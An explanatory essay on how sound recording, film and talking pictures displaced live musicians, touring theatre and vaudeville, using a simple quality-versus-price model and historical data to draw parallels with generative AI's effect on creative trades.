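# How live music and other cultural trades shrank when cheap substitutes became good enough, and what this suggests about generative AI

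## How can a worse but cheaper product empty a market?

Until the late nineteenth century, nobody could hear music without being near the person making it. Sound recording ended that, and film, radio and television did much the same for acting and comedy. Each gave audiences a cheap substitute for live performers, a product that serves the same purpose at a much lower price and usually at lower quality. Most of the paid work in several trades then disappeared, although many people still preferred the original. Since 2022, writers, illustrators, musicians and voice actors have faced a new group of substitutes in generative tools, which are AI systems that produce text, images, music, speech or video on request.

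Whether the older trades are a good guide to the newer ones depends on why a worse product could push out a better one. The explanation is mostly simple arithmetic, plus one fact about the cost of live performance.

### The work that live performers did

A British musician in 1906 was more likely to work in a theatre pit than on a concert platform. The clarinettist Basil Tschaikov, whose father entered the profession that year at the age of 12, describes the market in MusicWeb International's *Keep Music Live*. Theatres were the largest employers, but hotels, restaurants, cafes and park bandstands also hired a great many musicians, and a few of the larger seaside resorts kept summer orchestras of 40 or 50 players. Dances needed live musicians too. Much of the theatre work was humble. Many theatres paid a trio or quintet to play before the show, between the acts and as the audience left, and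 music-hall drummers provided sound effects for jugglers and clowns. The American market looked similar. A promotional blurb for a popular song, reprinted in *Will F. Denny*, a page on an early recording singer, claims that people heard the song in vaudeville, at picture shows, from park bands and from orchestras on excursion boats.

Kraft's *Stage to Studio*, a history of American musicians and sound technology, describes a "golden age" in the late nineteenth century, when demand for skilled instrumentalists often exceeded supply. In a review of the book, Tim Brooks (1997) notes Kraft's own warning that the period was somewhat atypical, which matters because a decline looks steeper when measured from an unusual peak.

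People rarely bought tickets for this music itself. Economists and licensing bodies separate featured use, where people come or pay for the performance itself, from incidental use, where it accompanies something else, such as a meal. What British pubs pay for music still depends on this distinction. PPL's *Background Music Tariff* (2026), which covers the rights in recordings, applies to music that creates an atmosphere and is "not a special feature of, or essential to, the main event". PRS for Music's *Public Houses Tariff ‘P’* (2026), which covers the rights in compositions, charges for featured music by the session, and it counts discotheques and karaoke as featured along with bands. Both live and recorded music can therefore be either featured or incidental.

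Under the same tariffs, a small pub that plays records or a digital music service in the background pays PPL £204.19 a year and PRS for Music £320.94, a total of £525.13 before tax. The Musicians' Union recommends £167.16 per musician for a pub engagement of up to three hours, according to Last Minute Musicians' *MU Recommended Live Rates* (2026). At that rate, a trio costs about £501 for one evening. For about £24 more, the pub can license recorded music for every night of the year, though it also needs equipment to play it.

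Recordings can be this cheap because they are non-rival goods, which means one person can use a recording without leaving less of it for anyone else. Baumol (2006), in *The Arts in the "New Economy"*, compares such goods to a Hanukkah lamp that burns continuously without using up its oil. The makers of a recording have to pay for the performers, the studio and the publicity first, but after that another copy costs next to nothing. One more listener in a half-empty concert hall also costs the promoter nothing, but a concert runs out of seats, while a recording's makers can spread their costs over a million listeners. They still have to recover those costs, so records have rarely been free, but a price of zero is close enough for working out what happened to live performers.

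### A model of quality and price

Most people would say the trio is better, so price alone can't determine whether the cheaper product replaces it. Economists need a way to weigh a difference in quality against a difference in price, and the usual one comes from *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978). The paper studies how a monopolist should price a range of goods, from basic to luxury, but its description of buyers is now used for other problems too.

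In a simple model, each buyer takes at most one unit. Buyers agree on which product is better but differ in θ, how much they care about quality. A buyer who pays price p for a product of quality q gains θq − p. Buyers choose the product that gives them the largest gain, and buy nothing if no product gives them a positive one.

In a numerical example, θ is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 1, and live performance has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.4. At first, only live performance exists. Someone with θ = 0.7 values a performance at 0.7, pays 0.4 and gains 0.3. Someone with θ = 0.3 would lose 0.1 by going. Everyone with θ above 0.4 buys, which is 60% of people.

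A free recording of quality s now becomes available. A live performance then has to be worth 0.4 more to the buyer than the recording, rather than just 0.4. The buyer gets θ − 0.4 from the live performance and θs from the recording, so they choose live only if θ(1 − s) > 0.4, or θ > 0.4/(1 − s).

| Quality of the substitute (s) | Lowest θ at which people still buy live | Share who buy live | Share who use the substitute | Former live buyers among them (share of all people) |
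|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 0.40 | 60% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 33% | 67% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the substitute has only six tenths of the quality of live performance, and at equal prices every buyer in the model would choose live. A survey would find unanimous support for live music even though the hall would be empty. Buyers choose live music only if the gap in quality is worth the gap in price to them, and with s at 0.6 even the keenest buyer, at θ = 1, gains exactly as much from staying in with the record as from going out. A substitute is good enough commercially when most buyers choose it given the price difference, which in this example means any s above 0.2.

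The fall also speeds up. Live sellers lose 10 points of the market as s rises from 0 to 0.2, another 17 as it rises to 0.4, and the remaining 33 as it rises to 0.6. This happens because the quality gap, 1 − s, is the denominator of a fraction, which grows faster as the gap shrinks. A trade that has lost only a few customers to an improving substitute could therefore still lose them all. Brooks calls unemployment among musicians an inevitable consequence of Edison's invention, which seems too strong, because five sixths of the live audience would have stayed if s had stuck at 0.2.

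Meanwhile, the share of people who buy anything rises from 60% to 100%. When the substitute is poor, most of its users come from the 40% who had never paid for live performance. At s = 0.2 they are four out of every five users, so not every play of a record takes work from a musician. Buyers' total gains rise from 0.18 with live performance alone to 0.30 at s = 0.6, and no individual buyer loses. The sellers bear all of the loss, as their receipts fall from 0.24 to zero.

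The value of s depends on the use as well as the machine. A scratchy disc might be a 0.3 to someone who wants to hear a great soprano and a 0.9 to someone eating dinner. When music is incidental, the buyer is often the landlord or hotelier rather than the listener, and he cares about how much more money a live band would bring in than a recording. For both reasons, incidental work should disappear first.

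The example has a single grade of live performance, but real trades have many. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, use the same θq − p with evenly spread θ, and their sellers are human makers of every skill level. Their AI system produces work at almost no cost, but only up to a quality ceiling. Makers with too little skill leave the trade, those with somewhat more adopt the AI, and the most skilled carry on by hand. The middle of the market shrinks because buyers won't pay enough extra for work slightly above the AI's ceiling to cover the cost of making it by hand. Zhang and Zhang also subtract a penalty from the value of every purchase, human or machine-made, for the trouble of searching through so much cheap output. If that penalty is large enough, cheaper output leaves people worse off overall.

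Their simulation deserves less weight than the algebra. They tuned its settings to a range in which some human creators survive and some do not, so its results are no evidence that any will survive in reality.

### Why live performance gets dearer

So far the live price has stayed at 0.4, but over the twentieth century it would have risen. Baumol and Bowen (1966) explain why in *Performing Arts*. Output per hour in the American economy had risen by roughly 2% a year for half a century. When car workers make 2% more cars an hour, their employer can pay them 2% more without raising the labour cost of each car. A string quartet still needs four players for half an hour, as it did in 1800. If the players' wages keep up with wages elsewhere, the cost of a performance rises by 2% a year for as long as the rest of the economy keeps improving. This tendency is known as the cost disease.

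An ensemble can put off the problem by letting its pay fall behind wages elsewhere. Peter Albin, an economist who reviewed Baumol and Bowen's book, pointed out that talented people then do something else for a living.

The cost disease can empty a market even if the substitute does not improve. In the model, if the recording's quality stays at s = 0.4 and the live price rises by 2% a year from 0.4, the price reaches 0.5 after about eleven years, and the share of people who buy live falls from 33% to 17%. A little after year twenty, the price reaches 0.6 and nobody buys live.

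Barbers and plumbers have the cost disease too, as Michael Rushton observes in ArtsJournal's *Cost disease in the arts* (2017), but nobody proposes to subsidise them for it. They raise their prices and go on offering something people want. The model suggests that performers find this harder because recordings compete with them. With no recording available, raising the live price from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the audience from 60% to 50%, but total receipts rise slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. With a recording at s = 0.4, the same price rise cuts receipts by more than a third. Barbers can pass their rising costs on to customers because a haircut has no recorded substitute. Albin argued in 1966 or soon after that every new broadcast channel and every improvement in recording worsened the relative position of live performance.

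Baumol later pointed out that the productivity growth that makes live performance more expensive also makes people richer, so a society can afford more of everything, including string quartets. In the model, this amounts to letting θ grow. If what people will pay for quality also rises by 2% a year, the two increases cancel and the live share stays at 33%. The cost disease shrinks the audience only if spending on live performance lags behind income. Baumol and Bowen's figures suggest that it did. As Albin summarises them, people spent more in total on live performance as their incomes grew, but a smaller part of each additional dollar. In *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, an interviewer asked Baumol whether the natural end of the cost disease was the death of orchestras. He declined to answer because that would mean predicting the future.

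A seller can also raise the price of the original deliberately. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photography site, that sells the work of two human creators alongside images from an AI system trained on that work. If the platform pays nothing for training data, the weaker creator stays only if she makes sales, and if she leaves she takes her data with her. The platform therefore keeps the price of human work low enough for her to sell some. If a law makes the platform pay for data, she can live on those payments, so the platform no longer has a reason to protect her sales. It raises the price of human work, and her sales drop to zero.

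The AI output has the same quality and price in both cases, so displacement, the loss of work because a substitute now does it, comes entirely from the price of the original. Both creators earn more under the law, but consumers are worse off. This is a theoretical result with two creators and one platform, and it depends on the platform controlling both prices. No record company ever controlled the prices of both records and dance bands.

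### When cheaper output adds jobs

Better technology has often led to more work, and nothing so far shows that it leads to less. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) starts from the identity that the number of workers in an industry equals the amount people buy divided by the amount each worker makes. Suppose output per worker doubles and competition halves the price. If people then buy three times as much, employment rises by half. If they buy only a quarter more, it falls by more than a third. Cheaper output adds jobs when the price elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning that a 1% price cut raises purchases by more than 1%, and removes jobs when it is below 1.

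In the classic case, American cotton, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more than three times as much labour as before. Employment later fell, and American producers of broadwoven cloth went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen's very rough estimates show the elasticity of demand for cotton falling from about 2.1 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.5 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.8 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He argues that this happens because people buy first for the uses they value most. When cloth is expensive, a fall in price lets them have a second shirt, and later curtains. Once they have the curtains, a further fall does little to increase how much they buy.

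This argument does not apply directly to recorded music, although listening must have grown enormously once records and radio made it cheap. Looms made weavers more productive, but each yard of cloth still took some of a weaver's time, so selling more cloth meant hiring more workers. Musicians need to play only once to make a record, however many people listen to it, so demand can grow a hundredfold without giving performers an extra hour of work. Bessen explicitly says that more demand for a product does not help workers whom a technology has replaced completely. He thought such cases were rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. But he counted only whole occupations, and "musician" survived as an occupation while most of the jobs Tschaikov described vanished.

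So with any new method, it matters how far demand grows and whether the method needs labour in proportion to its audience. Silent film needed more musicians as it spread, since each new cinema had to have at least a pianist, whereas a film with a soundtrack needed musicians only once, for the recording.

Recording also creates some work, and the amount depends on how many different recordings people want. Artistic work cannot simply repeat what came before, as Baumol notes, so each new piece requires new spending. If one live performer in the model serves each 1% of the population, sixty performers have work before the recording arrives, and thirty-three still do at s = 0.4. Recording studios might employ the other twenty-seven if the public wanted twenty-seven more acts on disc. But listeners who can choose any performer tend to choose the same few, so the money becomes concentrated among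 them, a pattern called the superstar effect.

### What the model leaves out

The example holds the live price fixed, but real sellers would cut it as customers left. At s = 0.6, nobody buys live at 0.4, but half the population would buy at 0.2. Receipts would then be 0.10, down from the original 0.24. In this case the jobs survive but pay collapses, so a count of jobs alone can miss most of the damage. How far sellers can cut prices depends on what performers could earn doing something else, and the cost disease keeps raising that amount.

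Another simplification in the example understates the harm to performers. It assumes that the cost of live performance shrinks along with the audience, but a band costs the same in a half-empty room. Imagine a town with a single hall, where the band needs receipts of 0.24, the amount it took in before recordings. With a recording at s = 0.4, the most the hall can take in at any price is 0.15, so it closes. A third of the town would still have paid 0.4 for live music and now cannot get it, so they are the exception to the claim that no buyer loses. In a city with ten such halls, four or five can close and their audiences can fill the others. Live work is therefore likely to disappear from small places well before large ones.

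The model also ranks everything on one scale, as though a concert were a very good record. Some people go to concerts to be in the room with a particular singer, or to be in a crowd. If a buyer values the occasion itself at more than 0.4, no recording will replace it, even a perfect one. This matters a great deal for featured uses but hardly at all for a quintet playing between the acts. The even spread of θ from 0 to 1 also rules out fanatics with a θ of 3, who would keep buying live music at s = 0.6 and well beyond. With enough such people, a trade shrinks to a niche and stays there.

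Finally, the model holds tastes and quality fixed, but both can change. People who grow up with recordings may come to judge a live band by how closely it matches them. Baumol remarks that children in middle-class homes still take music lessons, but that when the family really wants to hear some music it puts on a CD. He also worried about training, because comedians once polished their acts in front of a series of small audiences, and beginners lost those places to learn as minor venues closed. He had no data to show that standards had dropped, and he conceded that this was partly a matter of taste. Still, even a small drop would do harm in the model. With a substitute at s = 0.5, live performance keeps 20% of the market at quality 1 and none at quality 0.9.

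## What did film do to live theatre and vaudeville?

Touring companies had displaced most of America's resident theatre companies before film arrived. In the 1871–72 season the larger cities had fifty permanent stock companies, resident troupes that performed in their own theatres. Railways then made it practical to send a whole production from town to town. By 1880 only seven or eight of the fifty were left, according to theatre histories quoted in *The Rise of the Combination Company* (Walters, 2025). The touring troupes, called combination companies, numbered nearly 100 in 1876–77 and 282 in December 1886. By December 1904 there were 420 companies on the road in North America, which Vickery (2001) attributes to centralised control of the business.

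A touring company still had to pay its cast for every performance and could play in only one town on any night, while a film could be shown in many towns at once without paying its actors again.

### How a show became a product

At nineteen, Charlie Chaplin played three London music halls in one evening, travelling between them in a private bus. The economic historian Gerben Bakker (2009), in *Time and Productivity Growth in Services*, treats three halls a night as the most any live entertainer could manage. Barely five years later, Chaplin was appearing on film in thousands of venues every night.

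Film automated performance, because actors performed once and projectors replayed the result. It also standardised what audiences saw, giving all of them the advertised cast, with no understudies or second-rate scenery. Distributors could ship reels anywhere, so towns could trade performances like other goods. *How motion pictures industrialized entertainment* (Bakker, 2012) describes this as turning a labour-intensive service into a non-rival commodity.

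Ticket prices fell mainly because a cinema owner rented a film instead of paying a travelling cast, and the producer, like a record company, could spread the cost of making it over many copies. Film also made better use of buildings. Bakker (2007) points out in *Structural Change and the Growth Contribution of Services* that live venues depended on visiting performers, so opening at slack hours or in small places was often unprofitable. Film made it profitable in many of these cases. Competition probably also reduced profits. Trusts had controlled the supply of talent to theatres and vaudeville houses, and Bakker very tentatively estimates that the ratio of price to cost in live entertainment fell by 29% between 1900 and 1938.

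The first fixed cinemas, the nickelodeons, spread across the United States between 1905 and 1907. They charged five or ten cents, and Bakker notes that customers could stay as long as they liked. By 1909, cinemas had 52% of the theatrical seats on sale in Boston each week. A cinema seat cost 10 cents, a vaudeville seat 50 cents and a seat in a first-class theatre a dollar. If every venue had sold every seat at those prices, cinemas would have taken only 15% of the city's receipts.

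Many early filmgoers were new customers rather than people who had given up live theatre. One estimate is that 78% of New York's early film audience were working-class people who seldom went to the theatre. The model above predicts this pattern for a poor substitute.

But films improved quickly. Their average length rose from 80 feet in 1897 to 700 feet in 1910 and 3,000 feet, or about half an hour, in 1920. Producers competed for famous actors and bought the rights to well-known plays. The theatre historian Jack Poggi, whom Bakker quotes, says the galleries emptied first in the big cities, as the poorest theatregoers left for the cinema. Business and professional people followed as films became better and more respectable.

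### How far the live trade shrank

In 1917, a touring company could choose from about 1,500 theatres across the United States. By 1927 there were fewer than 500, including theatres that showed films five nights a week and would take a play on the sixth. The average number of companies on tour fell from about 300 in the first decade of the century to about 70 in the mid-1920s. Films were still silent during these declines. In 1919, the producer David Belasco wrote that motion pictures did not threaten "the path of real drama".

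Ray Henderson described the result in the *New York Times* in 1931, after a thirteen-week tour with the actress Ethel Barrymore. She played 66 cities but found only 28 buildings that had started as drama theatres, and 15 of those had become picture houses. Elsewhere she performed in picture palaces, civic lodges and school auditoriums. Henderson recalled that in 1910 almost every Southern city of 25,000 people had an opera house or academy of music, with at least one touring company a week in season. In the year before he wrote, no more than six companies had crossed the South.

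Resident companies had meanwhile made a modest comeback. Some charged ten to thirty cents a ticket, which put them in direct competition with films. There were 140 companies in 1929, and *Film Daily*, a New York trade paper, counted 80 on 1 December 1930.

Vaudeville, the variety show of songs, comedy and acrobatics, did even worse. A representative of its managers told the Federal Trade Commission in 1919 that 907 theatres were playing it, and *Billboard* reported nearly 1,000 in 1922. By 1931 the Palace in New York was the only "big time" house left. This comparison slightly exaggerates the decline, because the earlier totals include "small time" theatres, a few of which survived. The rest had become cinemas, some of which kept a few acts between films.

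### What the growth figures add

Bakker uses spectator-hours to measure how much entertainment people bought, which a count of theatres does not show. One spectator-hour is one person watching for one hour. A cinema with 500 seats produces 500 spectator-hours in an hour, and if it sells only 300 tickets, the other 200 are wasted. His estimates for the United States, in 1938 prices, are as follows.

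| | 1900, all live | 1938, live | 1938, film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator-hours sold (millions) | 249 | 155 | 6,883 |
| Ticket price per hour | 61¢ | 37¢ | 10¢ |
| Full-time workers, or equivalent | 68,000 | 30,000 | 175,000 |

Total output grew by 9.2% a year. Live output fell by 1.2% a year, while film output rose by 12.9%. Bakker attributes 1.2 points of the total growth to extra capital, 1.2 to extra hours of work and 0.9 to a better-educated workforce. The remaining 5.9 points are growth in total factor productivity, meaning output growth that extra inputs do not explain. No manufacturing industry matched that rate over the period.

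The figures in the 1900 column are rough estimates. No one surveyed ticket prices that year, so Bakker assumed averages for expensive, middling and cheap shows, and he estimated the number of workers by working back from later censuses. He chose figures that would understate productivity growth, and his 1900 ticket price is very close to the one he calculates from the 1909 Boston data. The estimates are not precise enough for the decimals to matter much, but errors of this kind are very unlikely to reverse the direction of the change.

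Bakker objects to Baumol and Bowen's treatment of live performance as a market of its own, which he compares to judging the textile industry since 1750 by the output of the village tailor. But he too finds that productivity in live performance grew slowly, at 0.6% or 0.7% a year, and he thinks the growth of cities, which allowed bigger venues, could account for all of that increase.

Total employment in entertainment, counting everyone from directors to ushers, tripled, but live work fell by more than half. The number of actors per 100,000 Americans rose sharply until cinema emerged, then stopped rising. The census recorded about 38,000 actors in 1930 and 19,000 in 1940, but it changed its definitions in between, so nobody knows how much of that drop was real.

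Pay also diverged. Real wages grew by about 2% a year in film, twice the national average, and by about 0.9% in live entertainment. By 1938 a full-time worker earned $2,023 a year in film and $1,325 in live entertainment. These comparisons are rough. Bakker had no wage data for either trade in 1900, so he used the national average for both. His 1938 figure for live workers is an average for all of "amusements and recreation", which includes billiard halls and golf courses, while the film figure includes Hollywood salaries. He acknowledges that people in the surviving drama theatres may have earned more than cinema staff.

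### Was it the price?

In 1931, seeing one play cost as much as seeing three to five films, but Bakker argues that rising incomes, rather than cheap tickets, caused the surge in demand for entertainment. He counts viewers' time as part of the cost and values each hour at the average hourly wage. Between 1900 and 1938, that wage rose from 27 to 78 cents, while the average ticket price fell from 61 to 10 cents per hour of entertainment. The full cost of an hour was therefore 88 cents in both years, yet people each watched about sixteen times as many hours in 1938.

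This is less secure than the productivity figures. If people valued an hour of leisure at half their wage, the full cost fell by a third, from 74 to 49 cents. Bakker also estimates how strongly demand responded to income by attributing all of the growth to income, so that estimate is not an independent check. Even on his own figures, film held the cost down, because an hour of live entertainment in 1938 had a full cost of $1.15.

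Rising incomes can explain why Americans bought more entertainment, but not why they bought it from cinemas. An hour at a play takes as much time as an hour at a film, so only the ticket price differs. If anything, higher incomes would have pushed people towards live shows. Bakker (2007), in *The Evolution of Entertainment Consumption and the Emergence of Cinema, 1890-1940*, finds from an American household survey of the mid-1930s that families with 1% more income spent about 1.5% more on films and 8% more on live entertainment. The second figure is so high partly because most families spent very little on live entertainment, but live shows were clearly the greater luxury. Without cinemas, rising incomes should have led to more live shows.

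Live entertainment had become cheaper relative to wages. An hour of it cost the average worker more than two hours' pay in 1900 and just under half an hour's pay in 1938. So the cost disease did not drive this audience away, at least not at the prices that surviving theatres charged. People left because film was cheaper still, at seven minutes' pay for an hour.

A comparison of Britain, France and the United States suggests that live entertainment kept more of its audience where film had less of a price advantage. In Britain in 1938, an hour of film cost 68% as much as an hour of live entertainment, compared with about 25% in the United States and France. Live entertainment still made up a quarter of spectator-hours in Britain, 10% in France and about 2% in the United States. Bakker calculates that relative prices explain nearly all of the difference between Britain and France but only a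 third of the difference between Britain and the United States. He attributes the whole difference between the United States and France to taste. This suggests that American audiences gave up live entertainment more readily than price alone would predict. The evidence is thin, because it covers only three countries and the British figures had to be corrected for tickets to sports matches.

Poggi concluded that people would not pay what it cost to keep live theatre going, except in the largest cities. That matches the order of events, since silent film displaced live theatre in small towns before talking pictures cut into Broadway's business.

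### Railways, radio and the Depression

Theatre people disagreed early on about why touring companies were declining. In 1916, Richardson's *The Sad Decline of Theatrical Road Companies* reported that producers blamed small cities for caring only about movies, while the small cities blamed the shows that producers sent them. Time magazine later reported the view that Broadway's risqué plays did not suit stricter places. Both criticisms of the plays may be fair, but a dull or indecent play loses more customers when there is a cinema nearby.

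An essay in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* lists higher railway rates among the economic forces that changed the theatre in the first two decades of the twentieth century. Higher rates must have hurt companies that moved a cast and scenery every few days. A producer recalled in *Vanity Fair* in 1926 that he had sent *Enter Madame* on tour after 43 weeks in New York, expecting to double its profits, and had lost money. Higher rates would also have widened the price gap between live shows and film, since a film travelled as a few reels. But they can't explain why vaudeville houses in big cities became cinemas, or why resident companies, which did not tour, closed.

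Radio came too late to start the decline, since touring began to drop sharply around 1910, a decade before regular broadcasting. Radio may have kept some people at home later, but cinemas had their best years yet from 1926 to 1930, when radio was growing fastest, so it was not discouraging people from going out.

The effect of the Depression is harder to separate from that of film because the Depression began just after sound arrived. But two thirds of the touring theatres had already gone by 1927, and Bakker finds that spending on live entertainment fell sharply with the first sound films, well before the Depression. Americans' spending on theatre fell from $1.33 per person before sound to $0.45 in 1938, while their spending on films rose from $3.59 to $5.11.

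The Depression still made the decline worse. Most of the recorded fall in resident companies came in its first year. When attendance dropped, cinema owners cut the vaudeville acts first because they believed people came for the film. Vaudeville, once a featured use, had become incidental in these cinemas. Stagehands lost their jobs along with the acts, as did musicians, whose work accompanying silent films was already disappearing. If the Depression had been the main cause, live entertainment should have recovered with the economy. Spending on it rose again in the 1940s but remained several times lower than spending on films.

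## What happened to cinema musicians when films gained sound?

Silent film took work from stage actors but created it for musicians. In *President Weber's Annual Report*, Weber (1931) told his union, the American Federation of Musicians, that theatres had employed hardly 10% of its professional members before film arrived. By the start of 1928 they employed about a third, or some 20,000 of 60,000. Early exhibitors had tried showing films without music, but audiences missed the glamour of the theatre. Thousands of small cinemas then opened, and for a few years they could not find enough organists.

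In Britain the growth was even faster. Davison (2012), in *Workers’ Rights and Performing Rights*, reports that in 1911 only 460 musicians in England and Wales described themselves as working in picture theatres. She cites estimates that by 1928 cinemas provided at least 16,000 full-time jobs and between 75% and 80% of paid work in music. Music was a large expense for cinemas, which had no cast to pay. When the Cinema House in Glasgow opened in 1911, its musicians cost twice as much as its manager. By September 1926 they cost £97 5s. a week, almost a quarter of the cinema's running costs.

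### Why cinemas stopped hiring musicians

In August 1926, Warner Bros. released *Don Juan*, which had no spoken dialogue but had a recorded orchestral score synchronized with the picture. Recorded scores did more than spoken dialogue to put cinema musicians out of work. A year after the film's release, only 140 sound machines were running in the United States. By the start of 1929, 1,300 cinemas had sound, and by the start of 1931, 13,128 of 21,993 did.

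A cinema that replaced a 15-piece orchestra with sound equipment could recover the cost in two to four months, based on figures in Allegro's *Music History* (2010), a New York musicians' union article that paraphrases the historian Robin Kelley. It puts the equipment at $9,000 to $15,000 and the orchestra at nearly $50,000 a year. But a small cinema might have only a pianist on $40 a week, and saving that wage would have taken more than four years to cover even the cheapest of these systems. Owners generally bought the equipment in instalments, and Weber says that sound films also cost more to show than silent ones, so the savings were mostly smaller than owners had hoped.

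Small cinemas must therefore have had another reason to convert, most likely that customers wanted talking pictures. Allegro gives weekly cinema attendance as 50 million in 1926 and 90 million in 1930. According to *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, the general manager of the Fox studio said in July 1929 that cinemas were doing 30% more business than in 1928. Saving the pianist's wage mattered little compared with this extra business, but once films came with recorded music, there was no work left for her.

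In small towns, the recorded score may have been at least as good as the live one. The conductor Walter Damrosch said that electrical devices often produced a better effect than the poor orchestras people had put up with there. Weber replied that "often" was not "always", that the larger theatres had plenty of good orchestras, and that Damrosch worked for the National Broadcasting Company. These are reasonable points about large theatres, but they don't address the claim about small towns. If the recording is both cheaper and better, the model in the first section predicts that nobody will pay more for a live player than for the recording.

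But early sound was often bad. Filmgoers complained of echoes and dialogue that was deafening in some seats and barely audible in others. Weber believed the public had developed a distaste for "canned music", at least in the larger cities. The attendance figures make this hard to accept but don't settle it. People bought speech and music on one ticket, and most had no chance to see a talking picture with a live orchestra, so nobody can tell from ticket sales what they thought of the music alone.

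### How many theatre musicians lost their work

Musicians employed in theatres paid 2% of their income into a union defence fund, so the fund's accounts provide the best national count. The number who paid fell from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 13,860 in 1929–30 and about 9,800 in 1930–31. *The Birth of the Talkies* quotes the US Bureau of Labor Statistics as concluding that about half of all theatre musicians had lost their jobs in two years. In New York's local branch, the number of members working in theatres fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

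The true loss was probably greater than half. *Allegro* gives about 22,000 musicians in cinema pits in 1926, when almost no cinemas had sound, so some had already gone by the time the count begins. The accounts also leave out non-union players, who were the great majority in small towns, according to *Labor Troubles*, a history of film workers in these years. Small cinemas were the most likely to dismiss all their musicians.

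Contracts delayed the losses. Many musicians had agreements for a whole season, and some for several years, which the union refused to let owners cancel. Owners who had installed sound had to keep paying musicians who now played little or nothing, or else buy them out. Weber reports payments ranging from $200 to $46,000, depending on how many musicians an agreement covered. The delay may explain why the union was slow to recognise the threat. In August 1928 Weber thought that talking pictures had eliminated only about 350 jobs nationally, but by the end of that year as many as 2,600 theatre musicians were looking for work. In 1929 his union put the number of unemployed at 3,000, while another musicians' organisation claimed 35,000, which was more than the union's total number of theatre players.

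The decline overlapped with the Depression, but nearly 6,000 of the jobs were lost between the first and second years of the count, when cinema audiences were still growing. The Depression mattered more for whether the musicians could find other work afterwards. Weber notes that it also cut employment in other kinds of amusement, so they could not absorb the musicians cinemas had let go.

### What the orchestra was for

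Nearly all the musicians who kept their jobs worked in theatres where the orchestra did more than accompany the film. At the largest "de luxe" theatres, such as the Roxy and the Capitol in New York, 50 to 75 musicians gave a concert and then played for a vaudeville show, before the feature film ran with recorded music. Theatres that mixed films with vaudeville employed between 7 and about 40 musicians, and still needed them for the acts. But most cinemas showed only films. They had employed between one and seven musicians solely as accompanists, and dismissed them all.

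Sound film ended an incidental use of musicians but left a featured one. The featured work was not secure, because many theater owners soon cut their vaudeville acts.

Federal investigators tested this more closely in Washington, D.C., in 1931. They chose the city because they believed the Depression had affected it less than any other city of its size, which gave them a better chance of separating the effect of sound from that of the slump. Every cinema there had also converted to sound, so they could see its full effect. Washington's cinemas were segregated, with 38 for white audiences and 12 for Black audiences. The table leaves out two white theatres that opened only twice a week and includes relief players.

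| Type of theatre | Theatres | Average seats | Musicians before | Musicians after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, de luxe with vaudeville | 3 | 2,680 | 78 | 61 | 22% |
| White, first-class downtown | 5 | 1,475 | 58 | 8 | 86% |
| White, smaller downtown | 5 | 296 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| White, first-class neighbourhood | 11 | 1,016 | 22 | 1 | 95% |
| White, smaller neighbourhood | 12 | 421 | 14 | 0 | 100% |
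| Black, first-class | 5 | 835 | 17 | 2 | 88% |
| Black, smaller | 7 | 302 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

White theatres displaced 108 of their 178 musicians, just over 60%, and Black theatres displaced 21 of 23, or 91%. The gap comes entirely from the three de luxe houses, which had no counterpart among the Black theatres. Without them, the white theatres went from 100 musicians to 9, also a loss of 91%. Large theatres that showed only films also lost most of their musicians. The five first-class downtown cinemas had nearly 1,500 seats each, but they kept only eight of their 58 players, all organists. Even the de luxe houses cut their orchestras, to 61 players in winter and 55 in summer, although the investigators had concluded from an earlier national survey that sound did not change the number of musicians in such theatres.

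The first Washington cinema installed sound in December 1927, and all of them had it by the middle of 1930. The musicians lost their jobs together in October 1930, when their union signed a new agreement with the theatre owners. Those in cinemas that converted early had therefore kept their jobs long after the owners could have done without them. A historian who looked only at the date of the dismissals might blame the Depression, which had begun a year earlier.

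The Washington study does not completely isolate the effect of sound. The investigators had no similar city without sound films for comparison, and the slump may have left the union less able to hold out for better terms. But a general fall in trade would not explain why cinemas that used musicians only as accompanists dismissed nine in ten of them while theatres that put them on the programme kept most. The study also counts only jobs that had existed, so it leaves out any work musicians might have had at two of the smaller Black theatres, which opened with sound equipment and never hired a musician.

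### A year later

The investigators then followed up 101 white musicians who had lost theatre jobs in October 1930. About a year later, 11 had full-time work in music, mainly in restaurants and hotels. Another 19 had part-time work, such as teaching, radio engagements or playing in the band at the Soldiers' Home. Twenty-one worked in other occupations, and 22 had no work. Of those 22, 13 depended on a husband, wife or child and 9 had no support. Twenty had left the city, some for jobs and some to look for them, and the investigators could not trace the remaining 8.

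Even 11 overstates how many musicians the music trade absorbed, because some hotel and restaurant orchestras had dismissed their own players and hired cinema musicians instead. There was little spare work to move into. Only 210 of the union's 443 professional members in Washington had permanent or temporary playing jobs. Another 305 members of the local branch played for extra money and earned their living elsewhere, including 64 government employees and 48 clerks.

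Interviews at about 50 homes describe some of the "other occupations" musicians took up. One organist had earned $62 a week. His theatre kept him on as chief usher at $10, plus $15 for doing its advertising, and he later became assistant manager of a different theatre at $40. A widow with two children went from $42.50 a week as an organist to $16 in a department store, then to about $25 in a clothing shop. A man who had once played with the singer Chaliapin at the Czar's opera put $5,000 into a music shop and was living off the capital. A 53-year-old former concertmaster worked in another music shop, played part-time and feared he was too old to join an orchestra.

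Others did well in other work. One pianist already had an advertising business, which grew by more than half once he could give it his full attention. A law student who had played to pay his way began practising law a week after his dismissal, and he earned less than before but liked his prospects better. The investigators found only two or three cases of real destitution, but most of the people they met were unhappy with their new circumstances and hoped to return to music.

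The investigators had chosen these musicians' city for its relatively healthy economy, so musicians elsewhere probably had a harder time. The follow-up stopped after a year, so we don't know how many of the 19 part-time players eventually rebuilt a career or how many gave up. It also left out the musicians from the Black theatres.

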